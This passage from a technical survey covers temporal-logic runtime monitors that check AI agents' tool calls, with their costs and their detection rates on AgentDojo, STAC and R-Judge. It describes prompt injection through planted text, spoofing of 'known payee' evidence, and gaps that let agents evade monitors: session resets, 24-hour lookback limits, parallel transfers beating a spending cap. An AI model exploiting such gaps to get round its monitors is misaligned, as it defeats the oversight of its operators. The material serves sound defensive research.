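| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 34% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 | 11% | 34% | 55% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the loop needs strong models. The Operations results support this, but the retail results are less clear. In retail, Qwen3 did better with Claude Sonnet's formulas (46%) than with Claude Opus 5's (39%), and Llama 3.1 did worse with GPT-5.5's formulas (9%) than with Claude Opus 5's (28%).

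The loop's own contribution is also uncertain. In another test, Claude Opus 5 wrote rules in the AgentSpec language both with the loop and with a simpler method that used four or five test cases as examples. Across 16 combinations of domain and agent, the loop's rules did better in six, worse in seven and equally well in three. The loop may help more with temporal formulas, for which there was no such comparison.

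### The labeller

Even a correct formula can give the wrong result if the events it is checked against are wrong. If an identity tool returns `match: true`, a program can read the result directly. But the tool might return "We found this customer, although the date of birth differs from our records." MENTOR passes text like this to a labeller, a language model that turns it into events while the agent is running.

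Before the first tool call, the labeller turns the user's request into one or more structured records. For the trip in the travel manual, it writes `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`, which creates the duty to book that route. After a tool returns free text, the labeller chooses one label from a short list, or none. For the identity tool, the list might contain "matched" and "not matched".

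Once the labels are assigned, the monitor is deterministic. But if the labeller chooses "matched" for the text about the differing date of birth, verified(c) becomes true and the gate allows the change, even though the monitor evaluated its formula correctly. The effect of a labelling mistake depends on the rule. A missed confirmation causes a false block, which somebody will probably notice. If the labeller misses a request, the corresponding duty never opens, and the verdict doesn't show the omission.

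This is still a narrower task than asking a language model to judge the whole run. The labeller reads one text and picks from a few options, and an auditor can compare each label with its text afterwards.

Anand and colleagues kept the formulas fixed and tested several labellers. The table again shows the chance that all three attempts succeed, for the retail domain and for a domain called Sneaky Sasquatch, whose tasks include treating a patient.

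| Labeller | Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for labelling | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Five open-weight models without this training | 2–7% | 5–9% | 35–44% | 25–28% |

In retail the choice of labeller made little difference, but in Sneaky Sasquatch a poor labeller was worse than having no gate. Without a gate, Qwen3 succeeded in all five attempts 33% of the time and Gemma 4 23% of the time, so their rates of success in all of three attempts would be at least that high.

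Qwen3-4B was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes. Anand and colleagues call the two labellers comparable. That fits most of their results, but over five attempts in Sneaky Sasquatch, the Gemma 4 agent scored 58% with Qwen3-4B and 79% with GPT-4.1.

### Compiled rules that cannot work

NOMOS checks a translation by looking for rules that could never work, whatever the policy means. A language model proposes rules for each clause of the policy in five separate attempts, using only conditions from a fixed list. An ordinary program then repairs or rejects faulty proposals and keeps the rules that recur in enough attempts. The resulting rules can express prerequisites and prohibitions but not duties.

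Yu and colleagues found such faults in 37% of the proposed rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy. None of the proposals named a tool that didn't exist. Instead, they combined real tools and conditions in ways that failed:

- The instruction to authenticate the customer first became a ban on all tools until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The agent could never have started.
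- The rule requiring the customer's "yes" also covered tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to look up a flight.
- Some conditions depended on an argument that the tool in question doesn't have.
- Some airline rules required authentication, although the airline domain has no tool for it.

A program can find these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. In a separate test without any of the checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model also made mistakes of the last two kinds, so checks are still needed with a better translator.

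These checks don't test whether a rule means the same as its clause. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded runs of an agent without a gate. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

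Comparing compiled rules with hand-written ones can also miss errors, because both sets may contain the same mistake. The compiled airline rules would have blocked 228 calls in the recorded runs, and a hand-written set blocked all 228 too. But both sets wrongly forbade every change to the flights of a basic-economy booking, although the policy lets these customers change cabin if they keep their flights.

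Translation can also omit a clause. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. A gate cannot enforce a missing rule, so somebody has to compare the finished rules with the policy clause by clause.

### Writing formulas directly over tool calls

AgentLTL does not translate from natural language. Its propositions already name specific tools, so it needs no model to match phrases to tools. If the results are structured, it doesn't need a labeller either.

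The work moves to the engineer, who has to understand the policy, the tools and the notation. The engineer also resolves the policy's ambiguities, and may do so without noticing. For example, an engineer who translates "confirm the customer's identity" as Called(find_customer) has decided that a search is enough, even if it finds nobody.

Elkoussy and Perez derived the constraints for their benchmark from reference runs, which avoids most of this work. But a customer service manual usually permits many different runs, and a single reference run doesn't show which of its steps were necessary.

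Automatic compilers need expert work too. For NOMOS, engineers prepared 34 conditions for three domains. For each condition, they wrote the code that evaluates it and listed the arguments it reads and the tools that can make it true.

The person responsible for a policy may be unable to read these formulas but can still label short traces. For the booking sentence, useful traces would include two changes after one identity check, a change requested by one of two owners, and a fourth attempt after three failed checks. These labels could replace the evaluator's in MENTOR's loop, so that the person responsible for the policy, rather than a language model, would decide what the sentence means.

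## How a monitor reaches a verdict and what it costs

A monitor evaluates its formula after every event, usually during the run. For most agent rules, this takes a small table and less than a millisecond per call. The extra calls that agents make, the language models that label text, and the work of writing the rules use more resources than the monitor itself.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

At 09:03 the payment agent has looked up A and paid A. The monitor has seen two events, and the run could continue in many ways. Its verdict depends on what all these continuations have in common:

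- **Violated for good**: no continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Satisfied for good**: every continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Undecided**: some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

A single call can permanently violate a prerequisite. If the agent pays C without a lookup, no later lookup can come before that payment. Permanent satisfaction is rarer. Under the "ever verified" reading, the lookup at position 1 permanently satisfies the rule for A, because every later payment to A will come after that lookup. The rule for all payees stays undecided, since the agent may still pay someone new. Under the "unchanged since verification" reading, even the rule for A stays undecided, because A's details could change.

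The receipt duty is undecided at every point of an unfinished run. If a receipt is missing, the agent may still file it, and if none is missing, the agent may pay again. The verdict comes only when the run ends. If the trace records that end as the event done, the duty can be rewritten as a condition on done:

> for every payee p: always (done → not (not receipt(p) since pay(p)))

The part "not receipt(p) since pay(p)" is true when the agent has paid p and filed no receipt afterwards, so the duty is still open. The formula now refers only to the past, so a done call can violate it just as a payment can violate the prerequisite. The rewritten rule works only if every run produces a done event. An agent that crashes or runs out of calls never violates it, so the surrounding software should add the event itself.

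Some current systems handle only rules that a finite run can break. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents with this limit. Dogwood, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about tool calls, has the same limit. Rules about what must eventually happen are still on its roadmap, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Rewriting a duty as a condition the agent must meet before it can finish might get around this, provided the agent ends its run with a call that the policy engine sees.

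Rules can also become impossible to satisfy together before any one of them is violated. Suppose one rule forbids payment after a fraud warning and another requires the agent to pay an invoice before calling done. If a warning arrives while the invoice is unpaid, each rule alone is undecided, but no continuation satisfies both. A monitor that checks the rules separately reports no violation until the agent pays or calls done. *Sapien* (2026) avoids this by describing whole permitted sequences of calls and allowing a call only if the history plus that call is the beginning of one of them.

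### One stored value per subformula

A monitor for past-looking formulas doesn't need to keep the trace. It stores one value for each temporal subformula and updates it after every event:

> (φ since ψ) now = ψ now, or (φ now and (φ since ψ) at the previous step)
>
> (once ψ) now = ψ now, or (once ψ) at the previous step
>
> (previous φ) now = φ at the previous step

All stored values start as false. It follows from the definition of "since" that "φ since ψ" is true if ψ has just happened, or if "φ since ψ" was already true and φ still holds. When formulas are nested, the monitor computes the inner ones first.

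To run the monitor by hand on the example trace, let fresh(p) stand for "not changed(p) since lookup(p)" and open(p) for "not receipt(p) since pay(p)". fresh(p) must be true at each payment to p, and open(p) must be false for every payee at done.

| Event | fresh(A) | fresh(B) | open(A) | open(B) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. lookup(A) | true | false | false | false | – |
| 2. pay(A) | true | false | true | false | passes |
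| 3. lookup(B) | true | true | true | false | – |
| 4. B's details change | true | false | true | false | – |
| 5. pay(B) | true | false | true | true | fails: B not fresh |
| 6. pay(A) | true | false | true | true | passes |
| 7. receipt(A) | true | false | false | true | – |
| 8. done | true | false | false | true | fails: B's receipt open |

At position 5, B's details aren't changing, so "not changed(B)" is true again. But fresh(B) was false at the previous position and the agent isn't looking B up now, so fresh(B) stays false, and only another lookup can make it true.

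The table needs no row for C, because a missing row means both values are false. If the agent pays C, the monitor finds no row and reports a violation.

This works because only finitely many payees can make fresh(p) or open(p) true. But "not changed(p)" is true of every payee whose details aren't changing, and no table can list them all. The monitor therefore tests this condition only for payees already in the table. Not every formula allows this. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues) explains that earlier online monitors accepted only policies in which the matching objects for every subformula could be stored. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) requires each "for all" to carry a condition that only finitely many objects meet. For example, a rule may cover every message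 that a hospital has sent, but not every possible message.

### Proposed calls and parallel calls

A gate needs the verdict before the call runs, so the monitor computes the new values provisionally. If the gate blocks pay(B), the monitor must discard them. Otherwise open(B) would become true and the agent would owe a receipt for a payment it never made. Sistla and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that a denied action leaves their monitor's stored state unchanged.

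A policy that caps a total can fail when calls run at the same time. Dogwood records one event when it authorises a request and another when the tool responds. InfoQ describes a policy that caps an agent's transfers at $5,000. The agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up responses, it allows all three, because none has completed when it checks the requests. Adding up requests instead makes it deny the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

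Checking a prerequisite, by contrast, requires the response to the earlier call, because a lookup may fail. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the response enters the record shortly after the call completes. An agent that looks up an account and immediately sends the transfer may therefore be refused, even though it made the calls in the right order.

The same guide's rule for one-time approvals permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. By InfoQ's reasoning, two transfers sent together could both use one approval, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. The alternate precedence template would catch this if pay(p) meant a request, because an earlier request to the same payee would use up the approval even before it completed.

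### Memory and time

If a formula has no variables, the monitor stores one true-or-false value per temporal operator, plus a record of whether a violation has occurred. Memory use stays constant as events accumulate, and the work per event depends only on the length of the formula.

When a rule contains variables, the memory needed to monitor it grows with the number of distinct objects. A rule with two temporal operators needs up to two values per payee, so 10,000 payees need at most 20,000 values, which a computer can easily store. A rule about approvals and payees needs a value for each pair that has occurred.

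The monitor can delete a row when all its values become false, for instance after the agent files a receipt. But "once lookup(p)" stays true after the first lookup of p, so under the "ever verified" reading the table grows with each new payee the agent looks up.

A time limit keeps memory from growing with the length of the run. For "once[0, 30 min] lookup(p)", the monitor stores the time of each payee's latest lookup instead of a true-or-false value and deletes the entry when it is more than 30 minutes old. In the example, A's entry expires after 09:30 and B's after 09:40, so the table is empty when the agent pays B at 09:41. Memory use now depends on how many payees the agent looks up in half an hour. A window such as "between 10 and 30 minutes ago" needs more memory. The latest lookup may be too recent while an older one qualifies, so the monitor has to store several lookup times per payee.

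A monitor that discards old history can miss violations. Sistla and colleagues point out that Dogwood looks back at most 24 hours by default, so a rule against uploading a copied secret allows the upload a day later. According to AWS, Dogwood's history also covers only one session. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets any count of earlier transfers.

Some systems search the history again at each call instead of updating a table. If each search reads every event so far, a run of n events requires n(n + 1)/2 reads. That is only 1,275 reads for 50 events, but about five billion for 100,000. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length of the log. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a query to a logical solver. When the run breaks a policy, the solver's output identifies the call responsible, whereas a stored "false" doesn't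 show when the violation happened. A monitor with a table could provide similar information by storing the position of the latest change next to each value.

### Labels that follow the data

In the table above, each payee's new value depends only on the event and that payee's previous value. Some security rules require values to pass from one object to another, and Tether differs from a monitor for temporal formulas in how it handles them.

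Sistla and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether keeps a label for each file. It allows the first upload, but the copy gives the report the inventory's label, "sensitive", so Tether denies the second.

A temporal formula can forbid the agent from uploading any file it copied from the inventory. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the engineer needs another formula for two copies, and another for three. For m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, the engineer needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Five kinds of action and three copies give 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 patterns, none of which matches a chain of four copies. In Tether, one rule covers a chain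 of any length because each copying action passes the file's label to the new copy.

Tether must also determine what a command does, so it runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the operating-system calls, and holds back network requests until the policy allows them. It keeps the changes only if the whole command passes. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data between them, which can cause false alarms. For instance, a search through all folders may open a secret file without using its contents.

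Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7% of the harmless runs in tests on recorded runs that it could fully model. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by replaying benchmark traces, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. On overhead, they report only that their tracing tool, strace, slowed the experiments and that faster tools exist.

### Rewriting formulas about the future

A monitor can also evaluate a forward-looking formula directly, by rewriting it after each event into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. If the formula is "eventually X", nothing is left to satisfy once X happens, and until then the formula stays the same. "Always X" becomes whatever X still requires, plus "always X" for later events.

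Let D be the receipt duty for A, "always (pay(A) → eventually receipt(A))". After the lookup at position 1, the formula left to satisfy is still D. The payment at position 2 changes it to "D and eventually receipt(A)". The payment at position 6 adds a second copy of "eventually receipt(A)", which the monitor drops because the formula would otherwise grow with every payment. The receipt at position 7 brings the formula back to D. When the run ends, any remaining "always" counts as true and any remaining "eventually" counts as false, so A's duty is satisfied and B's is violated.

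The rewriting can also happen before deployment. Anand and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are the possible remainders, and the monitor follows one edge per event. Each step is very fast, but the graph may be large. A remainder joins subformulas of the original formula using "and" and "or", so a formula with n subformulas has at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ remainders that differ in meaning. That bound is 256 for three subformulas and about 4.3 billion for five.

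Real rules usually stay far below the bound. The receipt duty for one payee has only two remainders during a run, one with an open duty and one without. But tracking 20 unrelated duties, each open or closed, in a single graph takes 2²⁰ points, or about a million. Twenty separate two-point graphs hold the same information, but with them the monitor can't detect when two rules have become impossible to satisfy together, as in the fraud-warning example.

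Past-looking formulas avoid much of this growth. A monitor with k stored values can be in up to 2ᵏ states, but it never has to list them. This is a practical reason to rewrite the receipt duty as a condition on done, where the past-looking version is short.

### Residual formulas for incomplete logs

A verdict can also be undecided because the log is missing an event that has already happened. If the supplier database sends its list of changes only at night, a monitor cannot determine at 09:41 whether B's lookup is still fresh.

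Garg and colleagues mark each basic statement true, false or unknown. Their program takes a log and a policy, evaluates as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns a residual policy containing only the parts it could not decide. For the payment to B, the residual would be "B's details did not change between 09:10 and 09:41". The nightly list then shows that they did change, and the program reports the violation without rechecking the rest of the run.

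Garg and colleagues developed the method for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. One of their rules, somewhat simplified, allows a hospital to send out a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. Suppose the hospital sent a record to the patient's doctor for "surgery", and a complete log contains no consent. The program confirms the recipient's role and the lack of consent. The residual is the statement that surgery is a form of treatment, which the method leaves for a person to judge. If the recipient were not the patient's doctor, the program would report a violation without human review.

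Proofs show that the program always finishes, that the residual contains only statements the log cannot settle, and that any extension of the log satisfies the residual exactly when it satisfies the original policy. If the log is complete up to the present and a finite run can break the rule, the method detects a violation at the earliest possible event.

Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. The other 43 would need more human judgement. They designed the method for audits after the fact, but it can also run during operation if the policy contains no duties and no conditions that need human judgement, and if all earlier logs are available.

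### Measured time per call

Anand and colleagues measured the average seconds per proposed tool call under several guards. MENTOR can deliver its verdicts as text, or it can change the probabilities of the agent's next tokens so that the agent is less able to write a forbidden call. AgentSpec checks fixed rules. DynaGuard asks a language model to judge each call, and another guardrail, Progent, lets a language model rewrite the rules during the run. These are the results for the Operations domain:

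| Guard | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.64 | 10.00 |
| AgentSpec | 0.57 | 0.64 | 9.95 |
| MENTOR, text | 0.73 | 0.75 | 9.58 |
| MENTOR, token probabilities | 2.26 | 0.99 | 10.52 |
| DynaGuard | 3.01 | 2.63 | 13.28 |
| Progent | 30.70 | 34.47 | 44.31 |

The text version of MENTOR adds at most 0.14 seconds with these three agents, so Anand and colleagues can fairly call its overhead negligible. That description doesn't fit the token version with Llama 3.1, which takes nearly four times as long per call as the unguarded agent. The slowest guards are the two that rely on a language model for their decisions or rules.

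These figures include the time the agent spends writing, so they are a poor measure of how long it takes to evaluate a formula. Evaluation can be very fast, as in the code-review example, where Bollig's monitor needed well under a millisecond per event.

Other recent measurements cover the software around a monitor. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system that runs coding agents in isolated workspaces, intercepts each tool call. This adds under a millisecond, or less than 0.04% of a typical model turn of 0.5 to 2 seconds. Confining a command to a restricted process adds about 6.7 milliseconds. In *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox that also logs what the agent does, the time per task, excluding the model and remote services, rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Logging accounted for only 0.07 seconds of the increase, so isolating the agent adds far more time than recording its actions.

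### Extra calls, labels and rule writing

The time per case also depends on how many calls the agent makes. In Operations, Llama 3.1 proposed an average of 4.8 calls per case without a guard, 8.7 with MENTOR's text version and 11.0 with its token version. Multiplying these averages by the seconds per call gives roughly 3, 6 and 25 seconds per case. In the retail domain, Gemma 4 averaged 2.6, 5.2 and 9.1 calls in the same three settings.

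Some of the additional calls are verification steps that the manual required and the unguarded agent skipped. A careful agent would make these calls even without a monitor. Others are retries after a block. Anand and colleagues don't report the two separately, so readers can't tell from their figures how much the gate itself adds. If a verification step needs a person's approval, the wait could be longer than any other delay described in this section.

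Labelling free text adds a fee. At the listed prices, MENTOR's labeller cost between 0.06 and 0.25 US cents per test case with GPT-4.1 mini, and between 0.30 and 1.24 cents with GPT-4.1. Labelling a million retail cases would cost about $2,500 with GPT-4.1 mini or $12,400 with GPT-4.1. The small model that Anand and colleagues trained for labelling has no fee per case, but it needs hardware to run on.

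The rules only have to be written once, but the money and labor this takes are harder to measure. Anand and colleagues used a $100-a-month subscription for the translation. If one month's subscription covers a manual and the agent then handles 10,000 cases, this adds one cent per case, excluding the cost of having people check the formulas. The policy for Tether has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues developed it by repeatedly having a language model revise the rules, replaying recorded runs and checking seven safety guarantees. They note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

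Testing the monitor adds work. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one policy written three times: in Python for use during the run, in the policy language Rego for auditors, and in MFOTL for MonPoly. The Python and Rego versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 generated traces. An organisation can therefore use a fast hand-written monitor and test it against an independent version.

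Temporal rules can also make a policy harder to analyse. Dogwood extends Cedar, a language whose rules apply to one request at a time. Cedar's tools can automatically analyse a whole set of rules, but according to InfoQ they don't work on temporal conditions. Tether shows that temporal rules don't always prevent such analysis, since its seven guarantees hold for action sequences of any length.

Finally, someone has to maintain the log. Dogwood's developers warn that the log's timestamps must be trustworthy, its events must be authenticated, and one customer's history must never reach another customer. Tool-call histories can contain sensitive data, so the organisation has to decide how long to keep them.

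## How well monitors detect violations in recorded runs

A monitor applies its formula exactly, so a wrong verdict comes from an unsuitable formula or an inaccurate trace. Researchers can measure how often verdicts are wrong by replaying recorded runs and comparing the monitor's alarms with the runs' labels. Kekatos and colleagues did this for three public collections. AgentDojo includes attacks that plant instructions in emails and other data, STAC contains 483 chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

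### Five general approval rules

The study's five general rules all require an approval before a risky action. For destructive actions, the rule is:

> for every action a: always (destructive(a) → once approved(a))

The other four replace "destructive" with another type of action.

| Type of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destructive | delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock |
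| Financial | transfer, pay |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload |
| Operating or configuring a device | set, execute, adjust |

A program first converts each run into events by searching the tool names for keywords. A call to a tool with "delete" in its name counts as a destructive action, and a call to one with "confirm" in its name counts as an approval. Calls that only read data produce no event. The MonPoly monitor then checks the events against the rules.

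An alarm means that the run broke a rule, not necessarily that it was an attack. The published rates measure how well the alarms predict the benchmarks' labels.

### How many runs the rules flagged

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs in the collection |
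| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The harmful AgentDojo runs are the attacks that succeeded. The agent in these runs was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, now an old model. Across the 22 models with recorded runs in AgentDojo, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

The STAC figure means little by itself, because a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. The AgentDojo figures are more informative, but they imply many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, then in 10,000 runs the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 harmless runs, or roughly 41 false alarms for each attack flagged. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking calls, though even reviewers would have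 a lot of work at that ratio.

The results also differ greatly between AgentDojo's four task areas:

| Area | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (team chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules flag almost everything because they can't distinguish an attacker's transfer from a customer's. Most customers also want the agent to move money.

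In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call. Kekatos and colleagues count the early alarms as chances to prevent the attack. But some may have been luck, since the rules also fire on risky steps in the user's own task.

The rules barely separated unsafe records from safe ones on R-Judge. Most of the unsafe records involve misinformation, bad advice or private information in a message. The harm is in the text, and the sequence of calls looks the same as in a safe run. Some STAC chains have this problem too.

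### Why the rules only detected risky actions

Approval events appear in only six STAC chains and two R-Judge records, and in none of the AgentDojo runs. Without approvals in the trace, "once approved(a)" is always false and the formula reduces to "never take a risky action". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The traces also lack real timestamps, so monitors can't check time limits.

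The alarms on harmless runs are therefore correct under the rule, since the agent did act without a recorded approval. But the rule is unsuitable because nothing in the task required one.

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a turn to approve a proposed action, so better logging would not help. Users in STAC average 2.61 turns. When the researchers searched these messages for permission instead of relying on tool names, they found it in 39 chains with a strict search and 70 with a loose one. The permission came before the harmful step in only three chains.

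The comparison set was 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose customer service policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. Users averaged 7.08 turns per run. A text search found permission before the change in 52.5% of all runs, or about 59% of the runs with a change, since 11.3% made none. This is only a rough guide to compliance, because the search can miss an unusually worded "yes" and doesn't establish which change the customer approved.

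τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. They also propose that future collections record twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | What a monitor could use them for |
|---|---|
| timestamp | time limits |
| actor | who called the tool or gave the approval |
| tool, action | the type of event |
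| object, recipient | object binding |
| source, trust_domain | where a piece of information came from and whether to trust it |
| approval_id | linking an action to a particular approval |
| session_id | whether a contact was known before this session |
| state_before, state_after | changes since a verification |

The software that runs the benchmark already has this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it should take little extra work. The researchers also want approvals to cover an exact payee and amount, but the list has no separate field for a payment's amount. An engineer would have to store the amount in one of the other fields or add a thirteenth.

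### Rules that name the payee

Although approvals are missing, the AgentDojo traces often show whom the agent paid and which accounts it had seen before. Kekatos and colleagues used this to replace the general financial rule with one about the payee:

> for every payee p: always (pay(p) → once known(p))

Here known(p) is true when p appears as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. A similar rule for the workspace area flags an email only if the recipient hasn't appeared in a contact or participant field. The table compares each new rule with the general rule it replaces. The general rate for banking is lower than in the previous table because it comes from the financial rule alone.

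| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, general | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace, general | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, naming the payee removed 45% of the false alarms and lost about 12% of the detected attacks. That is a good trade, but it is based on five runs. Across all models, the new rule stopped flagging 75 of 700 harmless banking runs and flagged no new ones. The study reports a very small p-value for this difference, but the new rule could not have flagged more runs, because it only adds a condition for raising an alarm. The comparison with lost attacks is better evidence that the rule is useful.

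A legitimate first payment to a new supplier still triggers a false alarm, and the other general rules produce false alarms too. With both new rules in the full set of five and results pooled across models, the share of harmless runs flagged across all four areas fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%. The detection rate hardly changed, going from 69.9% to 69.4%.

More detailed rules don't always raise fewer false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule that required a fixed sequence of calls. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the researchers had planted a wrong tool call, and it raised no alarms on the clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's checker passed, probably because the agents had reached acceptable results through other sequences of calls.

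### Errors in the event types

Errors in the keyword search changed the results. The approval keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched the last three letters of "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in their runs. Correcting the approval keywords raised detection in the Slack area from 40.3% to 63.9%. Because of another keyword, "transaction", the search counted tools that only list past transactions as financial actions.

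Kekatos and colleagues found these errors after seeing the first results and corrected them. But the corrected list still contains "grant" as a keyword for approvals, so a tool called `grant_access` would count as an approval even when an agent uses it to let a stranger into a house.

To measure the remaining errors, the researchers labelled 54 tools by hand and found that the keywords gave 47 of them the right type. Using the hand labels where available raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.3% to 43.9%. False alarms increased because the keywords had failed to match some risky actions. The main problem is therefore the rules and the missing approvals. An organisation that monitors its own agent has a limited number of tools, so it can avoid most typing errors by assigning each tool a type by hand.

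### Whether the history can be trusted

The rule about known payees depends on text in the trace, some of which comes from outsiders. If a monitor accepts any text that looks like account data, an attacker may be able to make an unknown payee appear known. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding misleading text to runs that the monitor had flagged. The verdict changed to "known" in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the workspace runs.

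They then changed the definition of known(p) to require an answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued. After the change, none of the misleading texts worked. The results on the original runs stayed the same, so a test without an attacker would have found no difference between the two versions. The new definition doesn't help if an attacker controls the database that answers the lookup.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to a gate for customer service agents. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence of the customer's approval. A confirmation covers one exact proposal and one version of the underlying data, and the agent can use it only once. The gate takes other facts from the service's own database. If a fact that a rule needs is missing or malformed, the gate blocks the call, so a condition such as "not revoked" can't become true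 just because the data is missing.

### Formulas and language-model judges

Many developers ask a language model to judge whether an agent followed the rules in a recorded run. The model can apply rules that nobody has formalised. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, an AI tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and evaluates recorded runs against them. In 424 runs from τ²-bench, AgentPex found violations that scoring the outcome alone had missed.

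Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, compared judges with a system called TRAC, which divides the work. A language model labels the events at each step, and a monitor evaluates LTL formulas on the labels by rewriting them after each event. The comparison used three simulated environments:

- In a delivery game, an agent transported 20 packages under 27 rules, for example that one package must arrive before another.
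- In a cooking game, the agent had four rules, such as examining every item immediately after taking it.
- In a science game with five rules, it had to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

Several language models played the games and sometimes broke the rules. The auditors then had to find every violation. Some judges received only the rules in English, some also received examples, and others were also told which propositions were true at each step. Alamdari and colleagues scored each auditor over 40 runs with the F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of violations it finds.

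TRAC consistently had the highest F1 scores. Even with a small model as the labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

The labels themselves were less reliable in the delivery game:

| Labelling model | Delivery | Cooking | Science |
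|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which is fair for two of the games. In the delivery game, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. All six models had almost the same accuracy there, so the cause is probably the propositions or the information the models received. A stronger model might not reduce the errors.

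The comparison also favours TRAC because the correct answers came from the same monitor, supplied with perfect labels. If a formula and its English version differ, a judge that follows the English loses points. The monitor also restarts a rule after each violation, so under "pay at most once" it would flag a second payment but count a third as a first. A judge would probably flag the third as well. When Yu and colleagues compared their rules with a judge, more than half of the disagreements came from different readings of one clause, so different readings could matter here too.

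Xiao and colleagues' results support a more cautious view. They describe their automata only as "competitive with" judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks, although the automata are much faster and always give the same verdict on the same trace. Their system also distinguishes an agent's violations from failures in its environment. If a policy service doesn't provide the authorisation data that a rule depends on, the system reports a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

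Judges and formal rules can also catch different violations. Sankar and colleagues recorded customer service runs by five Qwen models without a gate. A judge flagged violations in 9.7% of the runs. Replaying the same runs against the formal rules revealed at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed data, in 28 runs. The judge covered parts of the policy that the formal rules left out, but it could miss evidence that the rules checked. The judge was also the largest of the five models and graded its own runs, so the researchers treat the 9.7% figure as approximate.

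### Temporal reasoning without a monitor

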